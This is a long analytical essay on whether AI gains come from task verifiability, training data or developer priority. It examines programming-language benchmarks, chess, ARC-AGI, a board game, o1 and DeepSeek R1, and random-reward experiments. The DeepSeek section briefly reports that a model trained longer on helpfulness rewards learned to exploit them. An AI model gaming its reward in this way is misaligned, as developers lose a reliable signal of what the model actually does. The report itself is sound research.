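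*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on whether any practice on competition problems would have helped, whatever the language. It used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Practice in Go, PHP or Ruby steadily improved the model in that language, while practice in one of ten other languages improved it only slightly or made it worse. First fine-tuning the model on the same programs written in several languages made the skill carry over better, so the result depends on what the model learned beforehand.

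Training the 4B model to imitate a stronger model worked less well than reinforcement learning. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write Fortran solutions to about 2,000 of the problems and trained the 4B model to copy them. It reached 3%, against 15% with reinforcement learning. Sonnet itself scored only 12%, so its solutions were a weak source of training examples. When every available model is weak, a checker can be more useful than example solutions.

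A model can also produce the missing training data through practice. In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) worked with Ballerina, a language for connecting online services that barely appears in pretraining data. They had Qwen3-8B attempt problems, showing it compiler errors or a failed test until its program passed. They fine-tuned the model on the passing programs, then applied reinforcement learning. Its success rate on *MultiPL-E* problems rose from about 4% to 49.7%, without any Ballerina examples written by people. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured the same model, before special training, at 44% in R and 53% in Julia. The evaluations differ in their details, but practice appears to have raised the model's performance in Ballerina to roughly the level that ordinary training gives it in R or Julia.

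### Taking data away from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the model's training before releasing the weights, a rare case of a company removing data on purpose. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%; its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of the improvement over the predecessor (48 of 57.5 points).

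Data may still account for more than a sixth of the skill, because the 9.5-point drop reflects the removal of only one body of material while plenty of related material remained. According to the announcement by Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and the extra coding practice may have improved its hacking as well. If the removed material included practice tasks with automatic checks, removing it also reduced verifiable practice, and the scores can't separate that effect from the effect of having less data.

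### What else changes with the language

Rare languages have less public code than Python, and AI companies also give them lower priority, since few customers pay for work in Racket and practically none for work in Brainfuck. The gap between Python and Racket therefore reflects both differences, and attributing all of it to data is the omitted-variable error described earlier. The researchers who gave models extra pretraining on Gleam avoided this problem by comparing the same models before and after, with only the data changed. Their results show that data can raise scores without any effort from an AI company, but not how much of the original gap was due to priority.

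Skill that carries over from common languages biases the comparison in the other direction, because it raises scores in rare languages above what models could achieve by learning only from code in those languages. Giagnorio and colleagues found that models mostly did better in Lua than in R even though Lua has less public code, possibly because Lua looks more like Python. The models they tested solved up to 20% of the easier problems in Gleam and MoonBit, but some of those problems need only a line that would also work in Java. *CangjieBench* (2026), a test of 248 tasks in the new language Cangjie, argues that R and Lua have long histories and still appear in pretraining data, so neither is a clean test of how models perform with no data.

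Translating the problems adds some error. Giagnorio and colleagues dropped 33 problems from the two older benchmarks because they were too closely tied to Python. They used ChatGPT to draft the tests for Gleam and MoonBit, and had to make major corrections because it lacked knowledge of the languages. They then sent a sample of 50 to Gleam's creator, who mostly suggested style changes, so bad tests are unlikely to explain scores near zero. Flaws in the tests could more easily explain smaller gaps in scores. For example, R has only one portable way to read standard input, so a model's program can fail an input-and-output test in R even if its algorithm is right.

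Models may also split unfamiliar code into tokens in awkward ways. Sharma and Chopra tested this by giving models a correct Whitespace program to continue. The models could reproduce it exactly, so they can produce the right characters. Awkward tokens could still make a language slower to learn, though GPT-5.4's later score of 100% suggests tokenization wasn't a serious obstacle for that model.

Tools matter less for short problems, which need only a working compiler or interpreter. On real projects, poorer libraries and error messages could widen the performance gap between rare and common languages, and the benchmarks of short functions would not measure this effect.

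### Level and trainability

The results show that an automatic check isn't enough for a high level of capability. The same models, given the same problems and tests, ranged from 77% in Python to under 1% in Gleam. These comparisons can't show how much the check contributes to Python's 77%, because every language in them has one.

Gains from training were much less closely related to the amount of data. In the *Agnostics* experiments, models gained the most points in Fortran, which had the smallest known share of public code, and far fewer in R, which had five times as much. This fits Wei's verifier's law, which ties improvement in training to verifiability, and all five languages were equally checkable. Five languages are too few to rule out a modest effect of data. None of them is common, so we don't know whether the same training would have produced larger or smaller gains in Python.

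The pattern has to break down when a model knows almost nothing. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. The 32 attempts teach the model something only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails, which happens with this probability:

*chance of a useful problem = 1 − (1 − p)³² − p³²*

The chance that a problem is useful for training is about 3% when the early success rate *p* is 0.1%, 28% when *p* is 1% and 97% when *p* is 10%. Data that raises *p* from 0.1% to 1% therefore makes about nine times as many problems useful, whereas raising it from 10% to 20% adds almost none. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the change more gradual. When *p* is near zero, data and checkable practice multiply each other's effect, so data affects the gain per unit of training as well as the starting level.

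The untrained 4B model wrote correct Fortran in only 0.09% of attempts, even on the training problems, but that was enough for learning to start. For Fortran and OCaml, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues added a paragraph of advice on common mistakes to the training prompts but not to the final test prompts. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve at all, possibly because the problems were too hard for them. Samaraweera and colleagues likewise argue that reinforcement learning alone gives almost no signal when a model makes so many syntax errors that its programs rarely pass, so they had the model produce verified examples first.

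Their Ballerina result also adds an arrow to the causal graph, from verifiability to data abundance. A checker can separate good programs from bad ones, which allows a model to create training data that nobody has written. Data that companies generate this way is a mediator, as developer priority can be, so controlling for it would remove part of verifiability's effect.

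## Checkable puzzles and games that developers did not target

Puzzles and games make it possible to compare tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how much developers prioritize them. A program can judge a chess move or a finished Sudoku in moments, but few customers pay for a model that plays chess well. If verifiability alone produced capability, models would do well at almost any puzzle with a clear right answer, even if developers had not prioritized it. Leading models were initially weak at several such games, then improved very quickly, sometimes within months. The reason for the improvement is harder to establish because companies rarely disclose what they train on.

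Verifier's law suggests that models are weak at a checkable game until somebody trains them on it, and then improve fast. The scores recorded after a game attracts attention therefore matter as much as those recorded before.

### Chess data in GPT-4

Chess moves can be checked very reliably, because free programs such as Stockfish play far better than any person and can grade any move. Chess data is also plentiful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) got 54 billion tokens from just one year of games on one website (Lichess), using only those played at the faster time limits. That is nearly 2,000 times the amount of Gleam code that improved the Qwen models.

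All of this material is public, so companies differ mainly in whether they train on it. Karpathy uses chess to argue that such choices matter. He says the models' chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at OpenAI decided to add a huge amount of chess data. In a transcript of the talk, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says he saw this claim on the internet.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, uses chess puzzles as one of its tests. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games recorded as lists of moves, and only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800. (Elo is the standard scale of playing strength, and 1800 is a good club player.) Someone must have selected these games deliberately, because ordinary web pages aren't filtered by player rating. But the appendix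 doesn't give the number of games or describe GPT-3.5's data, so it doesn't show whether the amount of chess data increased between the two models.

Added data probably isn't the whole explanation. The models in the OpenAI paper came from the GPT-4 family and varied in size, and the larger ones solved more puzzles even without puzzle training. If they all trained on similar chess data, size helps too. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also less clear than Karpathy implies, because hobbyists found in 2023 that one variant, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played better chess than the chat version of GPT-4.

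Any improvement from the added games did not come from the chess engine, because pretraining taught GPT-4 to predict the moves people had played, good or bad, without grading them. Such an improvement would be an effect of developer priority on performance through training data, in a domain where moves could be checked but nobody had used those checks.

### Chess results since 2025

Models that reasoned well in mathematics and code did not necessarily play chess well. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had models play full games, first against an opponent that moves at random, and 35 models scored 0%. The best model reached an Elo of only 758 against a chess engine, about the level of an average online player. An earlier version of *LLM CHESS* identifies that model as OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting. The earlier o1 had already solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition.

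*ChessArena* (2026) found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, and that some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

*LLM CHESS* found that chess performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation. In the tests for *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, models failed to win even against an opponent making random moves, but they couldn't see the earlier moves. GPT-4 had learned chess from complete lists of moves, so a test that shows only the current position could miss much of such a model's ability.

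More recent models are much better. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test by the research group Epoch AI, contains 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 solved between 40% and 75% of the puzzles in samples of 20, which were slightly harder than the full set.

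It is unclear whether companies trained for these puzzles, but they could have, since Epoch also published the program that makes them. Google has also publicly shown an interest in chess. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 models led Google's own chess leaderboard, with a large gain over Gemini 2.5, and presented this as a sign of general progress.

A hobby leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives some reason to doubt that chess skill simply follows general AI progress. It estimates GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 1996 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, at 1963. These ratings, based on 61 and 51 games, are statistically indistinguishable, although AI advanced enormously in the ten months between the two models. Claude Fable 5.2 is at 1867, but from only 11 games. We would expect this pattern if Google had put more into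 chess than OpenAI or Anthropic, though the companies' models also differ in many other ways.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need no special knowledge, and a program can check the answer exactly. The third version consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player must discover the controls and the goal.

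The latest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that now runs the series.

| Version | Released | Early scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of a 2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits at release; 24% (winner of a 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best leading model at release) | 100% |

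In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which models had scored almost zero less than six months earlier. Two features of the test make the rise look steeper than it was.

One is the scoring rule. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by how many actions the AI took compared with people:

*level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The test also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions, so a model that would have finished with six times as many scores zero, the same as one that made no progress. Steady improvement would therefore not appear in the scores until a model could finish within the limit.

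The other is a change in how models take the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9% with a similar set-up, but at most 62.7% in the standard one, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. That is still over a hundred times the best score when the benchmark was released, so most of the rise must come from the models themselves.

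### Signs that companies trained on ARC puzzles

There is fairly good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzles were in at least one company's training data. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the ARC Prize Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each number stood for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

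Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop a company from targeting a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, keep the solutions that a checker accepts, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat. Millions of such puzzles could cover the possible rules so thoroughly that a secret puzzle would hardly be new to the model. The method needs a reliable checker, so verifiability makes a benchmark easier to target once a company decides to do so.

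There is evidence that companies paid attention to ARC-AGI-3, but nothing comparable to the colour codes. OpenAI featured the benchmark in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and had already published its study of the two settings. The foundation tried to make targeting harder by releasing only 25 games and keeping 110 deliberately different ones private, but anyone can still build games in the same general style.

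Models from different companies do look as if they had different preparation. The table gives scores from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

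Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the grid puzzles, but Sonnet 5.5 scores 28 times as high on the games. Results on both kinds of test can be checked perfectly, so verifiability can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have trained on similar games, or may just have trained more on long tasks in which a model acts and observes the results. The leaderboard also mixes results from different test set-ups, which could account for some of the gap.

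### Publishing a benchmark as a natural experiment

Publishing a task changes how much companies prioritize it but not how easy it is to check, so publication is a kind of natural experiment. If priority strongly affects performance, scores should rise faster after publication, once companies have had time to train their models.

ARC-AGI-1 was an exception to this pattern. A 2020 competition attracted 913 teams, and two more followed in 2022 and 2023 with prizes of $100,000 each. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the hidden puzzles was still only 33% after these competitions. It rose to 55.5% in 2024, during a competition with over $1 million in prizes. So for about four years, a perfect check, public examples and some prize money were not enough to produce a high score.

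A suitable method seems to have been missing. Leading companies' scores rose sharply with models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, models without such reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. This fits the prediction that the advantage of verifiable tasks should come mainly from reinforcement learning and be small after pretraining alone. However, companies became more interested in ARC at about the same time, and in 2025 four of them reported ARC scores when they released new models. The effects of the new method are therefore hard to separate from those of the extra attention.

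Publishing a benchmark changes more than developers' priorities, because it also creates data. ARC-AGI-2 came with roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems had played more than a million games of ARC-AGI-3.

The largest problem is that models were improving at almost everything. The usual remedy is called difference-in-differences:

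*effect of publication = change on the published test − change on a similar unpublished test*

The second change is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for a puzzle benchmark, though it would be simple in principle. A research group could build two unrelated kinds of game, publish one, keep the other's existence secret, and test every new model on both.

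### An obscure board game

Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, is the closest thing to an untargeted comparison. Epoch AI built a benchmark around it and chose the game partly because few people know it. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch uses, and software counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who had achieved 20. The models could take notes but did not improve over 10 or 30 playthroughs. They were especially bad at avoiding fatigue, which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

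Epoch thought focused training could probably fix this and that companies just hadn't prioritized it. It took the result as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they were trained on.

Two months later GPT-6 Astra did far better. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models from Astra onwards score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. Astra and the top human player had each found a powerful way to use one card. Epoch then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it.

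This is evidence against the simplest version of the priority explanation. Two months is little time for a company to notice a new benchmark, build practice games and train a major model on them, and there is almost no useful advice online on playing this version well. It seems more likely that Astra got better at unfamiliar games in general. Astra also reached its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at this time, so some of that gain probably came from the same general improvement rather than training on lookalike games.

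Priority could still matter in a broader sense, because companies may have targeted a general skill that the game happens to need. They want agents that can learn unfamiliar software by trying things, and training for that could easily help with board games. A later section discusses how far such training carries over to other tasks.

### Training directly on generated puzzles

Researchers can train models themselves instead of guessing which tasks companies targeted. Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and SynLogic, all from 2025, pair programs that generate puzzles with programs that check the answers, so researchers can produce as many training puzzles as they need. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained this way for Enigmata, beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on the project's own puzzle test.

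Even a small model can solve some ARC puzzles if developers train it for them. The winner of the 2025 ARC competition, a team from the chip company Nvidia, used a model with only 4 billion weights. The team trained it on many generated puzzles and then further on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading general-purpose model of the time, scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, though the two models probably faced different hidden puzzles.

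Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and no pretraining on language, yet solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

Chess shows the same pattern. *ChessArena* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the game, and the fine-tuned model performed nearly as well as reasoning models many times its size.

These results fit the idea that AI improves quickly in a checkable domain once somebody works on it. They don't show that checkability is the reason, because none of them includes a comparison with a hard-to-check domain, where the same effort might also have produced large gains.

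CompressARC, one of the ARC entries, suggests that puzzles may be easy to learn for other reasons. It has just 76,000 weights and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains from scratch for about 20 minutes on that puzzle's examples alone. It still solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the winner of the 2020 competition. Success at that level requires neither much data nor reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rules of many ARC puzzles are short and exact.

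A program can also generate unlimited new Sudokus to use as data, which isn't possible for many checkable tasks. Earthborne Rangers is just as easy to score, but a new game of similar quality needs a human designer. The ARC-AGI-3 team often found inventing new games harder than programming them. Progress on generated puzzles may therefore overstate how fast models would improve at checkable tasks in general.

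Training on easy puzzles may not help with hard ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, and the models improved on average but not on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

### Hidden training, selection and memory

All of this depends on knowing which games companies ignored, and outsiders rarely know. OpenAI's use of chess games is public only because of an appendix to a paper on a different subject, and the evidence about Gemini came from one line of its reasoning. The foundation's policy is to discount gains from models prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can do this only "to the extent possible", because it can't inspect a company's training data. A high score on a supposedly neglected game is therefore weak evidence that verifiability improves performance even when developers don't prioritize the task.

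Low scores are easier to interpret but come from an unrepresentative set of games. Chollet and colleagues design their benchmarks to be easy for people and hard for AI, and Epoch looked for a game at which models started out weak. Suppose models were good at 90 out of 100 games that no company had trained on. Benchmark designers would publish some of the other ten, and readers of the published results would conclude that models fail at games they weren't trained on. Epoch noted that models were already fairly capable at a wide range of one-off puzzle games, which suggests that they often do well without targeted training. The published failures show that models can fail at a game even when their answers can be checked, but we can't use them to estimate how often models fail at games developers did not target.

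Games may also be hard because they demand good vision or a long memory. Vision doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in these cases. Earthborne Rangers is almost entirely text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy, so it could evidently read the screen. The same help left it at 0% on another game.

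Memory strongly affects performance. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.0% when it kept its earlier reasoning. The games, the check and the model's training were the same in both runs. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that OpenAI had neglected this kind of game.

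## Which domains gained most from reinforcement learning

AI companies sometimes release a model trained to reason at length soon after a similar model without that training. If verifiability raises performance mainly through reinforcement learning, checkable tasks should improve more between the two models than hard-to-check ones. In 2024 and early 2025 they mostly did. But the size of the gap in improvement depends on the scale used to measure performance, and one company's scores on hard-to-check work rose sharply after it trained a model with a reward for that work.

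### Subtracting one gain from another

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the two gains:

*estimate = (C₁ − C₀) − (H₁ − H₀)*

*C* is the score on checkable tasks and *H* the score on hard-to-check tasks, with subscript 0 for models without reasoning training and 1 for models with it. If *C* rises from 40% to 70% and *H* from 50% to 60%, the estimate is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The gain in *H* is a proxy for the effect of other improvements, such as better pretraining.

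The estimate relies on three assumptions:

- **Parallel trends:** without the reasoning training, both groups of tasks would have improved by the same amount.
- **No spillover:** practice on checkable tasks does not affect hard-to-check ones. If it improves them, the estimate is too small.
- **No other change:** nothing else that affects the two groups differently changed at the same time.

The usual way to check for parallel trends is to see whether the groups improved at the same rate beforehand. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability clearly sped up around the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that harder-to-verify tasks may not have. Few benchmarks outside programming and mathematics cover enough generations of models to settle this.

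Even if all three assumptions hold, the estimate measures only how much the training helped the domains that received it. It would isolate the effect of verifiability only if developers had put equal effort into both groups of domains.

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's o1 was the company's first model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, giving these scores for a single attempt per question:

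| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| Graduate-level physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Graduate-level biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

Every test in the table has an answer key, yet the gains range from 3 to 65 points. Physics gained over four times as much as biology, although the questions come from the same benchmark and a program can mark both equally well. Physics problems involve more calculation, so the difference could come from skill carried over from mathematics or from calculations being easier to split into steps. Chance may also have played a part, because the biology set seems to have only 19 questions. OpenAI's majority-vote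 scores for biology (63.2%, 68.4% and 73.7%) correspond to 12, 13 and 14 right answers out of 19.

OpenAI asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, on work that is hard to check. People preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. For personal writing they preferred GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Because people judged every domain in the same way, automatic scoring can't explain why o1-preview's lead was larger in coding and mathematics.

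Safety is an exception to the pattern. There is no answer key for whether a reply to a harmful request is acceptable, but o1-preview replied safely to 93.4% of the most challenging harmful prompts, up from 71.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. The gain therefore fits the developer-priority explanation at least as well as the verifiability one.

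### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on two scales

The Chinese company DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained base, which makes them a better-matched pair. V3 had conventional post-training, and R1 had large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025), and the gains in log-odds are calculated from them.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
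|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 | 1.81 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 | 1.23 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0% | 87.6% | 17.6 | 1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 | 0.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 7.1 | 1.36 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 85.5% | 92.3% | 6.8 | 0.71 |
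| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 | −0.22 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no answer key. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's reply with another model's, and the score reflects how often the model wins.

Take MATH-500 as the checkable task and AlpacaEval as the hard-to-check one. In percentage points, the estimate is

*(97.3 − 90.2) − (87.6 − 70.0) = 7.1 − 17.6 = −10.5*

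so the hard-to-check task gained more. In log-odds, the same four scores give

*(3.585 − 2.220) − (1.955 − 0.847) = 1.365 − 1.108 = 0.257*

and the checkable task gained more. MATH-500 moves from fifth place in the table to second when the scale changes.

The reversal happens because V3 already scored so high on MATH-500 that it could gain at most 9.8 points there, compared with 30 on AlpacaEval. R1 eliminated 72% of V3's errors on MATH-500 and 59% of its losses on AlpacaEval, and log-odds reflect these proportional reductions.

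The choice of scale is part of the parallel-trends assumption. Two groups that start at different levels can't in general improve equally in both points and log-odds. Log-odds seem more sensible near a ceiling, but they also magnify noise there. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the standard error of its log-odds gain could be as large as 0.3, which is more than the estimate of 0.257. I don't think we can tell which test in this pair gained more. Replacing MATH-500 with AIME gives a positive estimate on both scales (23.0 points and 0.70).

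Performance on software fixes improved little, although tests can check them. DeepSeek explains that it had not applied much reinforcement learning to software engineering because long evaluation times slow the process down. This supports Wei's view that a check has to be fast as well as objective.

### What else differed between the models

Both comparisons violate the assumption that nothing else changed. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists reasoning data, scientific literature and non-public material from partner companies in the model's training data. Extra scientific literature could raise physics and chemistry scores without any reinforcement learning.

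Reasoning models also use far more computation when they answer. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum thinking time and found that accuracy rose with both more training and more thinking. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on competition problems from 2024. Extra thinking probably helps more with problems a model can work through in steps than with problems that depend on taste, so decomposability may account for part of the gap.

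Verifiability influenced how much training DeepSeek gave each domain. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps using only automatic checks in mathematics, coding and logic. For R1 itself, it used rewards for general helpfulness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with these rewards led the model to exploit them. In this case, developer priority is a mediator between verifiability and performance.

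R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison with its pretrained base because it had reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But a skill that is easy to check can still get worse if it isn't trained. A program can check whether an answer follows a format instruction, yet R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, down from 58.6% for the base model. DeepSeek had rewarded it for one fixed format, not for following varied instructions. R1 scored 83.3% after DeepSeek added instruction-following data.

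### Smaller models with nothing but reinforcement learning added

In 2025, academic groups released several pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a successor produced from it by reinforcement learning alone. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined four such pairs, in which each model had about 7 billion weights. The successors had been trained on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, and Lyu tested them on general multiple-choice questions.

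With standard scoring programs, the successors scored 22.5 points higher on average. Most of this gain came from how the models formatted their answers. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its successor put the letter B inside a box, as its training had rewarded. A program that accepted only boxed answers marked the first wrong and the second right. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that recognized both forms, the average gain fell to 4.0 points, so the change in format accounted for 82% of the original gain. The estimate from independent language-model readers was 77%.

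Scoring errors can bias a difference-in-differences estimate when they affect the two groups unequally. In ordinary mathematics tests, both models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so the format gain was close to zero. A researcher who used the multiple-choice questions as the comparison group would subtract 22.5 points instead of 4.0, and so understate the extra gain in mathematics by 18.5 points. The researcher could also mistake the error for strong spillover from mathematics to general knowledge.

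Lyu found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, so the 82% doesn't apply to reasoning models in general. These pairs compare a domain that received training with domains that didn't. They can't show how training affects hard-to-check work, because multiple-choice questions have answer keys.

### Random rewards as a placebo

Models can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the check on their answers. To test for this, in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The table gives the gains on MATH-500. The figure for rewarding correct answers comes from the paper's later conference version.

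| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer used as the key | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. The remaining 7.7 points depended on rewarding the right answers. This suggests that the training mostly drew out abilities the model had already learned in pretraining.

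The effect did not hold in other cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in the original experiments. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the test and found that random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it, and added little to a version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions.

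Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes work. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can increase the probability of a fragment of text, in proportion to its current probability. If the limit is 20%, a fragment with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can only rise to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen habits that were already common, such as Qwen's useful habit of reasoning about mathematics by writing code.

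*Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination, meaning Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly made problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with false rewards activates memorized answers in contaminated Qwen models.

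Contamination doesn't seem to fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also got gains in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. They think random rewards do less damage to strong models because these produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and attributed the reported gains partly to flawed evaluation.

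The most informative evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested snapshots of OLMo-2 from different points in its training on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model couldn't have memorized. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once the model had started a further stage of training on carefully selected data, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too.

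Mao and colleagues then trained two snapshots on the same written answers with the same random rewards. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the switch to selected data. With answers written by the earlier snapshot, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5%. The best run is a misleading measure because identifying it requires the correct answers. Over 16 runs, the later snapshot gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Since both had identical training signals, the difference must come from the models themselves.

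They also found that two snapshots with the same starting accuracy of 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, on the same task with the same check. Pretraining data can affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning without changing its measured starting score. This complicates the simple account in which data raises the starting level and verifiability raises the gain from training, so it is harder to credit verifiability with the whole gain.

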